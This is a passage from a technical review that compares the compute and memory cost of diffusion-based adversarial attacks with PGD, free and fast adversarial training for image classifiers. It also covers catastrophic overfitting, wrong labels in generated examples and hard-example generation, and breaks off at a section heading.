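The time per image counts failed attempts too, so each successful example takes longer. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, rebuilt AdvDiff and AdvDiffuser on the same version of Stable Diffusion and attacked ResNet-50 with both. AdvDiff succeeded 98.8% of the time and AdvDiffuser only 31.4%, barely more than the 28% of unattacked images that ResNet-50 misclassified. At these success rates, the ResNet-50 timings above would give about 9 seconds per successful example for AdvDiff and 23 seconds for AdvDiffuser. These figures are only illustrative, because the timings and success rates come from different experiments, and Dai and colleagues got a 95.4%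 success rate from their own version of AdvDiffuser. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also judged nearly half of AdvDiffuser's images invalid, and anyone training on them would have to find and discard those too.

Some attacks fine-tune the diffusion model for minutes or hours before generating the first image. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) lists 75 seconds per image for its own method and the earlier ProbAttack, and 12 to 30 seconds for three others, all on one Nvidia H100 data-centre card. The 75 seconds do not include fine-tuning. The concept-based attack fine-tunes for about eight hours on a set of pictures of one subject, which adds 29 seconds per image if spread over 1,000 adversarial examples of that subject. ProbAttack fine-tunes for about 20 minutes on a single photograph, which is worthwhile only if the attacker wants many versions of that photograph. Adversarial training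 normally needs one version of each photograph at a time, for many thousands of photographs.

The longest time is 125.33 seconds per image for ACA, measured on an Nvidia A100 with the small classifier MobileNet-V2. Roy, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAIGen*, copied this figure from another paper and compared it with much shorter times for their own attack on a V100, an older card, so the ratio reflects differences in both method and hardware. ACA takes this long even though it uses the constant-derivative shortcut, which avoids backward passes through the denoiser.

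A comparison on shared hardware supports the order of these results. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind DiffAttack, ran several attacks on two recent Nvidia cards, the L40 and the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell. Their own attack was 1.7 to 1.8 times faster than DiffAttack. It was 4.5 to 11.1 times faster than a group of attacks that includes ACA and NatADiff, which generates each picture from noise with a prompt naming both the true class and a wrong one. Dividing these ranges shows that the attacks in this group took roughly 2.5 to 6.5 times as long as DiffAttack. The separately measured times, 125.33 seconds for ACA and 29.9 seconds for DiffAttack, come from different cards, but their ratio of 4.2 falls within that range. ACA is therefore probably slower than DiffAttack by about this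 factor.

The number of denoiser passes alone is also a poor guide to the new attack's running time. The attack makes many small changes to the noisy image and uses the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients, to estimate which way to move. Its basic version uses only ten denoiser passes for sampling, compared with more than 600 forward and backward passes in DiffAttack, yet the reported speed-up is less than twofold. This is probably because it may query the classifier up to 360 or 720 times per image, depending on the setting, and the compressed image has to be decoded before each query. Like DiffAttack, it also spends time tuning the stand-in for an empty caption before the attack begins. A faster denoiser would therefore do little to shorten the running time of such an attack.

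### Why gradients through the sampler fill the memory

DiffAttack's 14 GB is far more than the other attacks use, and part of it is simply the weights of Stable Diffusion. Much of the rest comes from sending the gradient back through the sampler. Write each denoising step as a function, $x_{t-1} = F_t(x_t)$, and let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its input. For an attack that starts from the noisy image $x_N$ and denoises it in $N$ steps, the chain rule gives

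$$\nabla_{x_N} L = J_N^{\top}\,J_{N-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\;\nabla_{x_0} L.$$

The software never builds these matrices, which would be enormous. It starts with the gradient at the finished picture and multiplies from right to left, one step at a time. Each multiplication requires the activations, the intermediate values that the denoiser computed during that step, just as computing the derivative of $x^2$, which is $2x$, requires knowing $x$.

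Sampling runs from step $N$ down to step 1, while the gradient travels from step 1 back up to step $N$. When the backward pass begins, the activations of all $N$ steps must therefore be in memory at once. If one step's activations take up $A$, the total is roughly

$$M \approx M_{\text{weights}} + N \cdot A.$$

*Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports this limit for small perturbations meant to protect photographs from misuse by image generators. The perturbations had to survive purification by a diffusion model, and the direct way to find them was to backpropagate through the whole purification. With a 2 GB denoiser for 256 by 256 pixel images, five denoising steps took up to 25 GB of memory. Subtracting the model leaves 23 GB, or about 4.6 GB per step. At that rate, 20 steps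 would need about 94 GB, more than an 80 GB data-centre card holds, and 1,000 steps would need about 4.6 terabytes.

DiffAttack also backpropagates through five steps but fits into 14 GB. The two figures are not directly comparable because the models and image sizes differ. One likely reason for the gap is that Stable Diffusion works on a compressed image, which has only 28 by 28 positions for a 224-by-224 picture.

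Checkpointing, a standard technique in deep learning, avoids most of this storage. The program keeps the noisy image after each step but discards the activations. During the backward pass, it reruns one step at a time to recover that step's activations, then deletes them after use. A 256-by-256 colour image takes about 0.8 MB in 32-bit format, so 1,000 of them need 0.8 GB. With the figures from Yang and colleagues, the total would stay at about 7 GB for any number of steps up to 1,000. But the denoiser has to run forwards twice and backwards once for every step. If a backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, the sampler needs 50% more time than it would without checkpointing.

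The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used to attack their own purification defence, saves memory in a different way. It treats denoising as a continuous process that follows a differential equation. In the simplest case, without fresh noise, this is $dx/dt = f(x,t)$, and the gradient $a(t) = \partial L/\partial x(t)$ follows an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

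A solver starts at the finished picture and follows both equations back to the starting point, recomputing $x(t)$ along the way instead of storing it, so memory use doesn't depend on the number of steps. The solver still has to evaluate the denoiser and its derivative at every step, and Yang and colleagues point out that the method doesn't reduce the time complexity. They also warn that gradients can vanish or explode over such a long chain, a problem that neither technique solves. They avoided the chain by attacking the denoiser's predictions at single, randomly chosen noise levels.

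### Why memory also costs time

A graphics card carries out thousands of operations in parallel, and one small image passing through ResNet-50 leaves most of the card idle. Standard attacks therefore process many images at once. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports that MI-FGSM processed 43.5 images per second on ResNet-50 in batches of 64, using 8.37 GB. That is 0.023 seconds and 0.13 GB per image, compared with the 0.2 seconds and 0.3 GB that Chen and colleagues measured for a single image. Batching is probably the main cause of the ninefold difference in speed, though the two papers may also have used different cards. Memory limits batch size. In the batched tests, an attack called RAP had to run on 16 images at a time because larger batches did not fit.

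DiffAttack leaves very little room for batching because one image takes 14 GB of the RTX 3090's 24 GB. A second image would share the model's weights but would still barely fit, if at all. An 80 GB card would hold at least five images. MI-FGSM, at 0.13 GB per image, could fit about 180 images on the RTX 3090. A large denoiser also uses more of the card's computing capacity on a single image than ResNet-50 does, so DiffAttack would probably gain less from a larger batch even with enough memory.

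The 150-fold difference between DiffAttack and MI-FGSM probably understates the gap in real training, because MI-FGSM runs in batches there. At 43.5 images per second, MI-FGSM would process about 1,300 images in the 29.9 seconds that DiffAttack needs for one. This estimate combines measurements from two papers with different set-ups, so only its order of magnitude is reliable.

Stopping early saves less time in a batch than it does for a single picture. VENOM switches off its guidance once a picture fools the classifier, and it ends the attack after the first successful run. In a batch, the easy pictures finish first but hold their places until the hardest one is done, unless the program keeps replacing finished pictures with new ones.

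Adversarial training makes the memory shortage worse, because the classifier being trained needs space on the same card for its own activations and weight updates. Checkpointing makes room for a larger batch, which can recover some speed. But the larger batch can make up for the 50% extra computation that checkpointing adds only if the card was partly idle before.

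## From one example to a whole training run

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The training runs in this section last between 10 and 205 epochs, so on a large dataset a few extra seconds per image add up to months or years of computation.

### The cost of one epoch

Let $n$ be the number of training images and $g$ the cost of one classifier gradient. Counting the weight update, an epoch of training with $K$-step PGD costs

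$$C_{\text{PGD}} = n\,(K+1)\,g.$$

*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) gives the same estimate, and measured times fit it well. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed CIFAR-10 epochs on a single RTX 2080 Ti. An epoch took 13.1 seconds with one gradient per image, 25.4 seconds with a single-step attack and 104.9 seconds with seven-step PGD. These times are in the ratio 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, close to the formula's 1 to 2 to 8.

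For guided diffusion, AdvDiff is a convenient case. It makes $N$ sampling runs of $T$ steps, and each step takes two denoiser passes and one classifier gradient. With $d$ for the cost of a denoiser pass, an epoch costs about

$$C_{\text{diff}} \approx n\,\big[\,N\,T\,(g + 2d) + g\,\big].$$

The last $g$ is again the weight update. (The formula leaves out one small item, the extra gradient that AdvDiff computes on each finished picture.)

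In the ImageNet setting of $T = 200$, a single attack run guided at every step needs 20 times as many classifier gradients as ten-step PGD, and all five runs together need 100 times as many. These counts leave out the denoiser. If one denoiser pass takes as much compute as one classifier gradient, a single run takes 60 times as much compute as the PGD attack.

A faster denoiser would help other methods more. DiffAttack computes only 30 classifier gradients, so if denoising took no compute, it would need three times as much compute as ten-step PGD. Diff-PGD computes ten, so it would need the same amount as PGD.

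### ImageNet in GPU-days

Chen and colleagues measured attack times on one RTX 3090 that can be used in these formulas. DiffAttack took 29.9 seconds per image, so attacking each of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images once would take 38.3 million seconds, or about 443 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics card running for a day. MI-FGSM, the ten-step attack, took 0.2 seconds per image and would need about three GPU-days. Neither figure includes the time for weight updates.

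DiffAttack isn't an extreme case. At 8.6 to 8.9 seconds per image, AdvDiff would take about 130 GPU-days per epoch, and at 125 seconds per image, ACA would take about five GPU-years, though those timings come from other experiments.

All these figures except AdvDiff's and ACA's are for one image at a time, and batching would change the times for both the diffusion attacks and the gradient attack. The ImageNet timings of Wong and colleagues suggest how much batching speeds up the gradient attack. With one gradient per image, a pass through ImageNet took them 34 minutes on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, or 2.3 GPU-hours. Ten gradients per image would therefore take about 23 GPU-hours, a third of the single-image estimate, even though the card is older. DiffAttack would have to become about 150 times faster to match even the unbatched time of MI-FGSM.

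### Why examples go stale

The obvious way to save computation is to generate each adversarial example once and train on it for many epochs. The difficulty is that every weight update makes the examples weaker. Suppose the model has just trained on a batch of adversarial examples $x'$ with learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the average loss on that same batch becomes

$$L(\theta - \eta\nabla_\theta L,\; x') \;\approx\; L(\theta, x') - \eta\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x')\rVert^2.$$

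The second term is never positive, so a small step lowers the loss on the examples that the inner loop found. After the step, different inputs raise the loss most, and finding them requires a new search against the updated weights.

A single update changes the model little, but an epoch contains many updates. Shafahi and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 256 images per batch, which makes about 5,000 updates per epoch. An example kept for the next epoch is therefore about 5,000 updates old when the model sees it again, and is partly a transfer attack from an earlier version of the model.

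Some gradient attacks reuse old perturbations as starting points. FGSM-PGI, one of the methods compared in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), starts from gradient information gathered earlier in training, then takes a fresh step against the current weights. The method in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) also carries gradient information from one epoch to the next. A trainer could refresh an old diffusion example in the same way, with one gradient step on its pixels, but the part of the attack aimed at the current model would then be an ordinary pixel perturbation.

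The need for fresh examples also limits how much extra hardware can help. Many cards can work on one batch in parallel, but they can't start the next batch until the weights are updated. With 256 images per batch and a separate card for each image, an ImageNet epoch with DiffAttack would still take 5,000 batches at 29.9 seconds each, or about 42 hours. Fifteen epochs would take 26 days on 256 cards. Larger batches would shorten this, but only with more cards.

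### The break-even point

Reuse spreads the cost of an example over several epochs. If generating it costs $c_d$ and the model trains on it for $r$ epochs, each use costs $c_d/r$. A PGD example costs $c_p$ and serves once. The weight update is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the two methods cost the same when

$$\frac{c_d}{r} = c_p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = \frac{c_d}{c_p} = \frac{29.9}{0.2} \approx 150.$$

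For ImageNet with 5,000 updates per epoch, this works out as follows:

| Epochs per example | Seconds per use | Cost relative to a fresh gradient attack | Age at last use, in updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 | 150 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 15 | 45,000 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 10 | 70,000 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 495,000 |
| 150 | 0.2 | 1 | 745,000 |

Many training runs end long before epoch 150. Wong and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier for 15 epochs. If a trainer generated every example before a run of that length and never replaced any, generating them would still take ten times as much compute per use as a fresh gradient attack. By the last epoch, the examples would also be out of date, because the classifier would have gone through 70,000 updates since they were generated.

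Using AdvDiff's time per image would lower the break-even point to about 44 epochs. Batching would raise it, since the previous section's batched estimate put the ratio for DiffAttack at around 1,300. The calculation also favours diffusion by treating an old generated example as equal to a fresh PGD example and assuming that PGD examples are never reused. But it leaves out the possibility that the model might learn something from diffusion examples that it can't learn from PGD examples, which could justify the extra computation.

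### Free adversarial training

Ten-step PGD is also far from the cheapest attack available for training. In 2019 Shafahi and colleagues found a way to do adversarial training in about the same time as ordinary training. A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, while standard adversarial training computes them in separate passes. Their method, which they call free adversarial training, uses both:

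1. Run the classifier forwards and backwards on the perturbed batch to get both gradients.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move each pixel of the perturbation by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction of the pixel gradient's sign, and clip the result to the budget.
4. Repeat on the same batch, $m$ times in all.
5. Go on to the next batch, starting from the perturbation left over from the last one.

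The method divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the total number of gradients the same as in ordinary training. The pixel gradient in step 3 comes from the weights before the update in step 2, so each perturbation is one update old when the model trains on it, but this evidently does little harm.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 780 minutes, free training with $m = 8$ took 785, and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. The free-trained model classified 46.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained model. On unmodified images, the free-trained model was slightly less accurate, at 86.0% compared with 87.3%.

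The results on ImageNet were more mixed. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, free training took 3,016 minutes on four P100 cards and reached 31.8% accuracy under 100-step PGD, while training with two-step PGD took 10,435 minutes and reached 36.3%. Repeating batches more times also lowered accuracy on unmodified images. With a budget of 2/255, it fell from 71.2% when each batch was repeated twice ($m = 2$) to 58.1% at $m = 8$, while a normally trained network reached 76.0%.

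Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, later used the same technique to train diffusion models themselves. The technique ran 2.6 times faster than PGD and gave comparable or better results.

### Fast adversarial training

Wong and colleagues returned to the single-step attack that Mądry and colleagues had found inadequate. They suspected that free training worked because it starts each attack from a nonzero perturbation. *SORA* (2026) traces the reuse of perturbations between batches to universal perturbations, which fool a model on many different images. Wong and colleagues saw little reason for a perturbation made for one batch to suit the next, and their CIFAR-10 results support this. Starting from the previous batch's perturbation gave 42.4% accuracy under PGD, while starting from random noise gave 44.0%.

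Fast adversarial training draws a random perturbation within the budget $\epsilon$, takes one step of size $1.25\,\epsilon$, clips the result and updates the weights. It computes two gradients per image. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained this way for six minutes on one GPU reached 45% accuracy under PGD attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 2/255, fast adversarial training reached 43.4% in 12 hours on four GPUs, while free adversarial training reached 43.3% in 52 hours.

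Wong and colleagues got much of this speed from changes unrelated to the attack: half-precision arithmetic, a learning-rate schedule that needs far fewer epochs and, on ImageNet, smaller images at the start of training. With the same schedule and arithmetic on CIFAR-10, seven-step PGD needed 17.5 minutes to reach 45%, less than three times as long as the single-step attack. In a longer run it reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, while the single-step attack's best result was 46.1% in 12 minutes, so some of the time saved came with lower robustness.

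These methods make diffusion even slower by comparison. The whole ImageNet run of Wong and colleagues took about 49 GPU-hours. One epoch of DiffAttack, on a newer card, would take as long as about 220 such runs. When the comparison is with a single gradient step of 0.02 seconds, the break-even point rises from 150 epochs to about 1,500.

The same shortcuts would speed up a diffusion attack less. A shorter schedule saves time with any attack, but free training saves time by computing fewer classifier gradients, which account for only about 2% of DiffAttack's time. Cutting DiffAttack to a single round, the counterpart of a single PGD step, would still take about one second per image, or 15 GPU-days per ImageNet epoch. One round might also be too few to fool the classifier.

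### Catastrophic overfitting

In single-step training, accuracy under PGD can collapse partway through, often within one epoch, while the network remains robust to the single-step attack. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. When they started the attack from zero instead of from random noise, the finished network classified 85.2% of unmodified images correctly and 0% under PGD. A random start with a step of $2\epsilon$ also gave 0% under PGD. They suggested that the single-step attack produces too narrow a range of examples, because starting from zero it changes each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ or not at all, so training never includes the values in between. Stopping the run just before the collapse gave a network with 38.9% accuracy under PGD.

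Researchers still explain the collapse in different ways. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that controls a model's output.

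Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a network on CIFAR-10 with the plain single-step attack and saved its weights every 100 batches, about a quarter of an epoch. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unmodified images rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

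Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the path, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training therefore has almost no gradient that would pull the weights back. As a remedy, Pan checks accuracy under PGD on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average if accuracy drops more than eight points below its best.

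Pan's single-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it. With the reset, mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, about the same as for PGD training, and a run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD. Because there were only four runs, Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%. The reset fails with the plain single-step attack, because the average eventually drifts there too.

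Other single-step methods come close to PGD too. Pan and Yao trained the same network for 100 epochs with each method and obtained these results on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 2,647 |
| Free adversarial training | 44.3% | 1,979 |
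| Single step, random start | 43.1% | 1,902 |
| Single step, zero start | 37.3% | 1,996 |

NuAT and LIET modify single-step training to try to keep it stable. Pan helped to develop LIET, so the comparison is not fully independent, but the code is public. A method that is stable on one dataset may not be stable on another. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, NuAT fell to 10.2%, while LIET reached 19.9% and PGD 19.8%. FGSM-PGI reached 19.6%, but its peak memory rose to 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for the plain single-step attack, probably because it stores information for every training image.

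Someone who shortened a diffusion attack to save time might see a similar collapse, and would need a stronger attack to detect it. Pan's check runs PGD on 1,000 held-out images per epoch, which takes little time. Running DiffAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs instead would take 8.3 GPU-hours, while an epoch of fast adversarial training on ImageNet took Wong and colleagues 3.2 GPU-hours on average.

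## What training on generated adversarial examples gains

The break-even calculation doesn't show whether a classifier can learn something from diffusion examples that it can't learn from PGD examples. There is some reason to hope so, because PGD-trained classifiers do badly against diffusion examples. Chen and colleagues reported that AdvDiffuser had a success rate near 100% against the top models on RobustBench, and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models there rely on adversarial training.

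Other attacks have had similar results. Dai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet with PGD examples. AutoAttack, which can make only small pixel changes, fooled it 56.2% of the time, and AdvDiff fooled it 92.4% of the time. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) generated images against an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on two adversarially trained networks, which misclassified 65% and 67% of them. An ordinary ResNet-152 misclassified 72%, so adversarial training had given little protection. Only a training experiment can show whether training on the generated images would fix this weakness.

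### AdvDiff's experiment on handwritten digits

Dai and colleagues ran such an experiment on a small scale. They trained ResNet18, a small image classifier, on MNIST in three ways and measured each version's accuracy on unmodified digits and under attack by PGD and AdvDiff. For one version, they used AdvDiff to generate 10,000 training images, 1,000 per class.

| Training | Unmodified digits | Under PGD | Under AdvDiff |
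|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.0% | 0.7% | 7.9% |
| On AdvDiff examples | 99.2% | 16.8% | 32.6% |
| On PGD examples | 95.2% | 79.2% | 13.5% |

Each kind of training helped most against its own attack. PGD training raised accuracy under PGD by 78.5 percentage points but accuracy under AdvDiff by only 5.6. Training on AdvDiff examples added 24.7 points under AdvDiff and 16.1 under PGD, so it carried over to the other attack better than PGD training did. It also cost no accuracy on unmodified digits, where PGD training lost 3.8 points. (The gain of 0.2 points amounts to about 20 test digits and could easily be chance.)

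Training on AdvDiff examples protected against AdvDiff much less than PGD training protected against PGD. It removed only 27% of the ordinary network's errors under AdvDiff, while PGD training removed 79% of the ordinary network's errors under PGD. AdvDiff still fooled the network trained on AdvDiff examples two times out of three.

Dai and colleagues probably generated the images only once, since they give the size of the set but never mention regenerating it as the network changed. If so, most of the training used stale examples, and the experiment doesn't show what training on fresh ones could gain.

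Dai and colleagues attribute the weak result to the random noise from which AdvDiff starts. Because there are infinitely many starting points, AdvDiff can always generate adversarial examples unlike those used in training. This is partly convincing, since PGD stays close to a given image, whereas AdvDiff can generate a digit in any handwriting, so its examples cover a much wider range. But an infinite supply can't be the whole explanation. PGD can also produce infinitely many perturbations of one image, and people can write a 7 in infinitely many ways, yet ordinary training on MNIST's 60,000 digits gives 99% accuracy. Robustness depends on how well the training examples cover the range, and 10,000 fixed images may be too few.

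PGD training normally uses far more examples. If Dai and colleagues followed the standard procedure, they generated a new example for each of the 60,000 training digits in every epoch. Ten epochs would give 600,000 examples, each made against the model's current weights. The comparison therefore reflects the number and age of the examples as well as the kind of attack.

The set is probably small because generating examples takes so much computation, although Dai and colleagues don't say so. A digit takes 1,000 denoiser passes per run, so 10,000 digits took at least 10 million passes. The MNIST settings allow ten runs per digit, which would bring the total to 100 million. Matching ten epochs of PGD training would take 600 million passes even at one run per digit. In the supplement, Dai and colleagues list slow generation as a limitation of AdvDiff. They also recommend using its examples for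 adversarial training because the examples are varied and lie close to the classifier's decision boundary. However, the examples in a fixed set gradually stop being close to that boundary.

An older experiment with GANs is further evidence against the infinite-noise explanation. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) trained an MNIST classifier on the unrestricted adversarial examples of Song and colleagues, which also start from random noise. Accuracy on such examples rose from 12.8% to 84.5%, while accuracy on unmodified digits fell from 99.5% to 98.2%. Results were similar for photographs of house numbers and of faces. Part of the gap between 84.5% and AdvDiff's 32.6% may come from how the test images were made. Poursaeed and colleagues don't say whether they generated them against the retrained classifier or the original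 one, and the retrained classifier would find images made against the original easier to classify correctly.

### Images that really change class

Wrong labels may also have weakened the AdvDiff training set. If AdvDiff starts generating a 3 and steers it towards an image the classifier labels as an 8, the result may be a real 8. Training on it with the label 3 would teach the network to classify an 8 as a 3.

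To measure how often this happens, Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out the digits that had changed class. Each person judged five images per class from each method, which gave 1,000 judgments per method. Participants marked the digit as changed in 102 judgments for AdvDiff and 425 for the GAN attack of Song and colleagues. Dai and colleagues attribute the difference to the GAN's compact input, in which a small change can alter the whole picture, while AdvDiff spreads many small changes over the sampling process. At a rate of 10%, AdvDiff's training set of 10,000 digits would still contain about 1,000 wrong labels.

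Collins and colleagues found a similar rate on ImageNet. They showed 60 NatADiff images to each of 22 people and asked whether each image contained the true class, the class the attack was aiming for, or neither. The answers were 91% true class, 7% target class and 2% neither. They had kept the guidance towards the target class weak, because stronger guidance sometimes made that class appear in the picture. An attacker who strengthens the guidance to fool a more robust classifier therefore risks more wrong labels.

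The true error rate on ImageNet could well be higher. Collins and colleagues used only 148 easily recognised classes out of 1,000, because untrained people often can't tell similar classes, such as dog breeds, apart. One version of NatADiff targets the wrong class most similar to the true one, so it may turn a picture of one breed into another without an ordinary viewer noticing.

Removing the wrong labels makes each usable example more expensive. If generating a picture costs $c$, a share $s$ of the pictures fool the classifier, and a share $q$ of those have changed class, the cost per usable example is

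$$c_{\text{usable}} = \frac{c}{s\,(1-q)}.$$

Dai and colleagues report that AdvDiff has a 92.1% success rate against the ordinary ResNet18 on MNIST. With $q = 0.102$, AdvDiff must generate an average of 1.21 digits for each usable one. The GAN attack, with a success rate of 85.6% and $q = 0.425$, must generate about two.

The formula leaves out the time needed to check the images. At five seconds per image, one person would need about 1,800 hours to check a single epoch of ImageNet, and as long again for every epoch with new images. A second classifier could check much faster, but adversarial examples often fool other classifiers too. NatADiff's images, made against ResNet-50 with the most similar class as the target, fooled ViT-H, a large vision transformer, 45% of the time. If about 9% of the images had really changed class, ViT-H would wrongly reject at least a third of the whole set.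 It would also reject the images that fool several networks, which may be the most useful ones for training.

RiskyDiff, the method from *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models*, tries to prevent the problem during generation. It guides the sampler with image and text embeddings of the intended class, and uses a score for how well the image still fits that class. The paper reports that training on high-scoring samples improved the target classifier's generalisation. This supports keeping the labels correct, but better generalisation does not imply robustness to deliberate attacks.

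### GAN examples generated during training

Poursaeed and colleagues got the best results for generated adversarial examples in their main experiment, which used a GAN and generated the examples during training. Their generator, StyleGAN, builds an image from style variables, which control large features such as the camera's viewpoint or the furniture in a bedroom, and noise variables, which control fine detail. The attack starts from a random image and finds the class to which the classifier gives the lowest probability. It then backpropagates through the classifier and the generator, and moves the variables a small step towards that class. It repeats this step until the classifier gets the image wrong.

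Poursaeed and colleagues discarded any image that needed more than ten steps, to avoid unrealistic pictures. They trained on equal numbers of unmodified and adversarial images. To check the labels, they showed each of 4,800 adversarial images to three workers, and the majority vote matched the intended label 99.2% of the time. Stopping early probably helped, because it gave the images little chance to change into another class.

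They trained an Inception-v3 classifier on LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches, and tested it against five attacks. Recolouring changes an image's colours, a spatial attack distorts its geometry, and a perceptual attack limits how different the image looks instead of how far each pixel moves. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Training examples | Unmodified images | StyleGAN attack | PGD | Spatial | Recolouring | Perceptual |
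|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN attack | 89.5 | 78.4 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 52.3 | 28.9 |
| PGD | 81.2 | 6.3 | 56.7 | 5.1 | 37.9 | 2.8 |
| Perceptual attack | 72.4 | 18.3 | 40.1 | 46.3 | 42.5 | 30.1 |

An ordinarily trained classifier got 88.9% of unmodified images right and none under the StyleGAN attack. The classifier trained on StyleGAN examples did slightly better on unmodified images and much better under the attack. It was also far more accurate than the PGD-trained classifier against spatial, recolouring and perceptual attacks, although neither had trained on any of these. Under PGD, it was 17 points less accurate than the PGD-trained classifier. Generated examples can therefore protect against a broader range of attacks than PGD examples do, but they don't replace PGD examples where small pixel changes are the main concern.

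Some of the gain may come from extra data. StyleGAN was trained on LSUN, so its images gave the classifier new scenes as well as adversarial ones. The comparison doesn't include a classifier trained on unattacked StyleGAN images, which would have separated the two effects. On CIFAR-10, accuracy similarly rose from 96.1% to 96.5% on unmodified images and from 0% to 76.4% under the StyleGAN attack.

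This attack needs much less computation than a diffusion attack. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through StyleGAN and the classifier, so an example that the filter keeps needs at most ten classifier gradients, the same number as ten-step PGD. AdvDiff, a diffusion attack, needs 400 denoiser passes for one run on ImageNet.

Using a GAN doesn't by itself make an attack fast. Dai and colleagues timed the GAN attack of Song and colleagues, with BigGAN as the generator, at 11.2 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 9.2 seconds for AdvDiff. The limit of ten steps matters as much for speed as the one-pass generator.

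### Hard images instead of adversarial ones

Two groups have used diffusion to generate images that are hard for the current classifier, without requiring it to misclassify every one. Both generated new images during training, which is closer to an inner loop than using a fixed set, as AdvDiff did.

In *Active Generation for Image Classification*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) set aside part of the training data and checked after each epoch which of those photographs the classifier got wrong. They used the misclassified photographs to guide Stable Diffusion, keeping the main object similar, which helps preserve the label, and varying the background. They also used gradients from the classifier to adjust the text embedding, the numerical form of the prompt, to make the images harder to classify.

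This method raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet by 2.26 percentage points with about 130,000 generated images. An earlier method had gained 1.78 points with 1.2 million. Huang and colleagues report that generating an ordinary Stable Diffusion image takes about three seconds on an Nvidia V100. At that rate, 130,000 images would take 4.5 GPU-days and 1.2 million would take 42. Guidance makes generating the 130,000 images slower, but probably not enough to cancel the saving.

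Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained vision transformers entirely on generated images. Training starts on an ordinary generated set. Whenever accuracy on real validation images stops improving, the diffusion model generates more images and adds them to the set. The guidance increases the entropy of the current classifier's prediction,

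$$H = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $y$. Entropy is highest when the classifier considers all classes equally likely, so the guidance looks for images that leave it undecided. AdvDiff, by contrast, looks for images that the classifier assigns to one particular wrong class.

On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the guidance raised accuracy from 61.6% to 68.0% with the same number of images. Adding images in stages without guidance was hardly better than generating them all beforehand, so the benefit came from adapting the images to the classifier. Accuracy fell when the guidance exceeded a certain strength, and Askari-Hemmat and colleagues think harmful outliers caused the drop.

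On an H100, a guided image took 1.82 times as long to generate as an ordinary one, a small increase compared with the time AdvDiff or DiffAttack takes. On the full ImageNet, training on 640,000 images generated in two stages gave 47.9% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for 13 million ordinary images generated beforehand. Because only the second half of the 640,000 used guidance, generating them all would take about as long as generating 900,000 ordinary images, roughly a fourteenth of the time for 13 million.

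Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also tracked images that the classifier misclassified when the images were added to the training set. Earlier versions of the classifier had made fewer errors on them, and later versions learned to classify them correctly. The older images were still useful as ordinary training data, and making the newest ones twice as likely to be selected didn't change accuracy. A classifier can therefore improve with only occasional batches of new images. The experiments didn't test robustness to an attacker who adapts to the latest weights, which is a harder goal.

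The closest test used ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that classifiers often get wrong. A classifier trained on 9.1 million images from the staged method got 13.4% of them right, compared with 9.4% for an earlier classifier trained on 64 million ordinary generated images. A classifier trained on 1.3 million real photographs got 29.4% right.

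## Cheaper generation: fewer denoising steps and generators trained on attacked images

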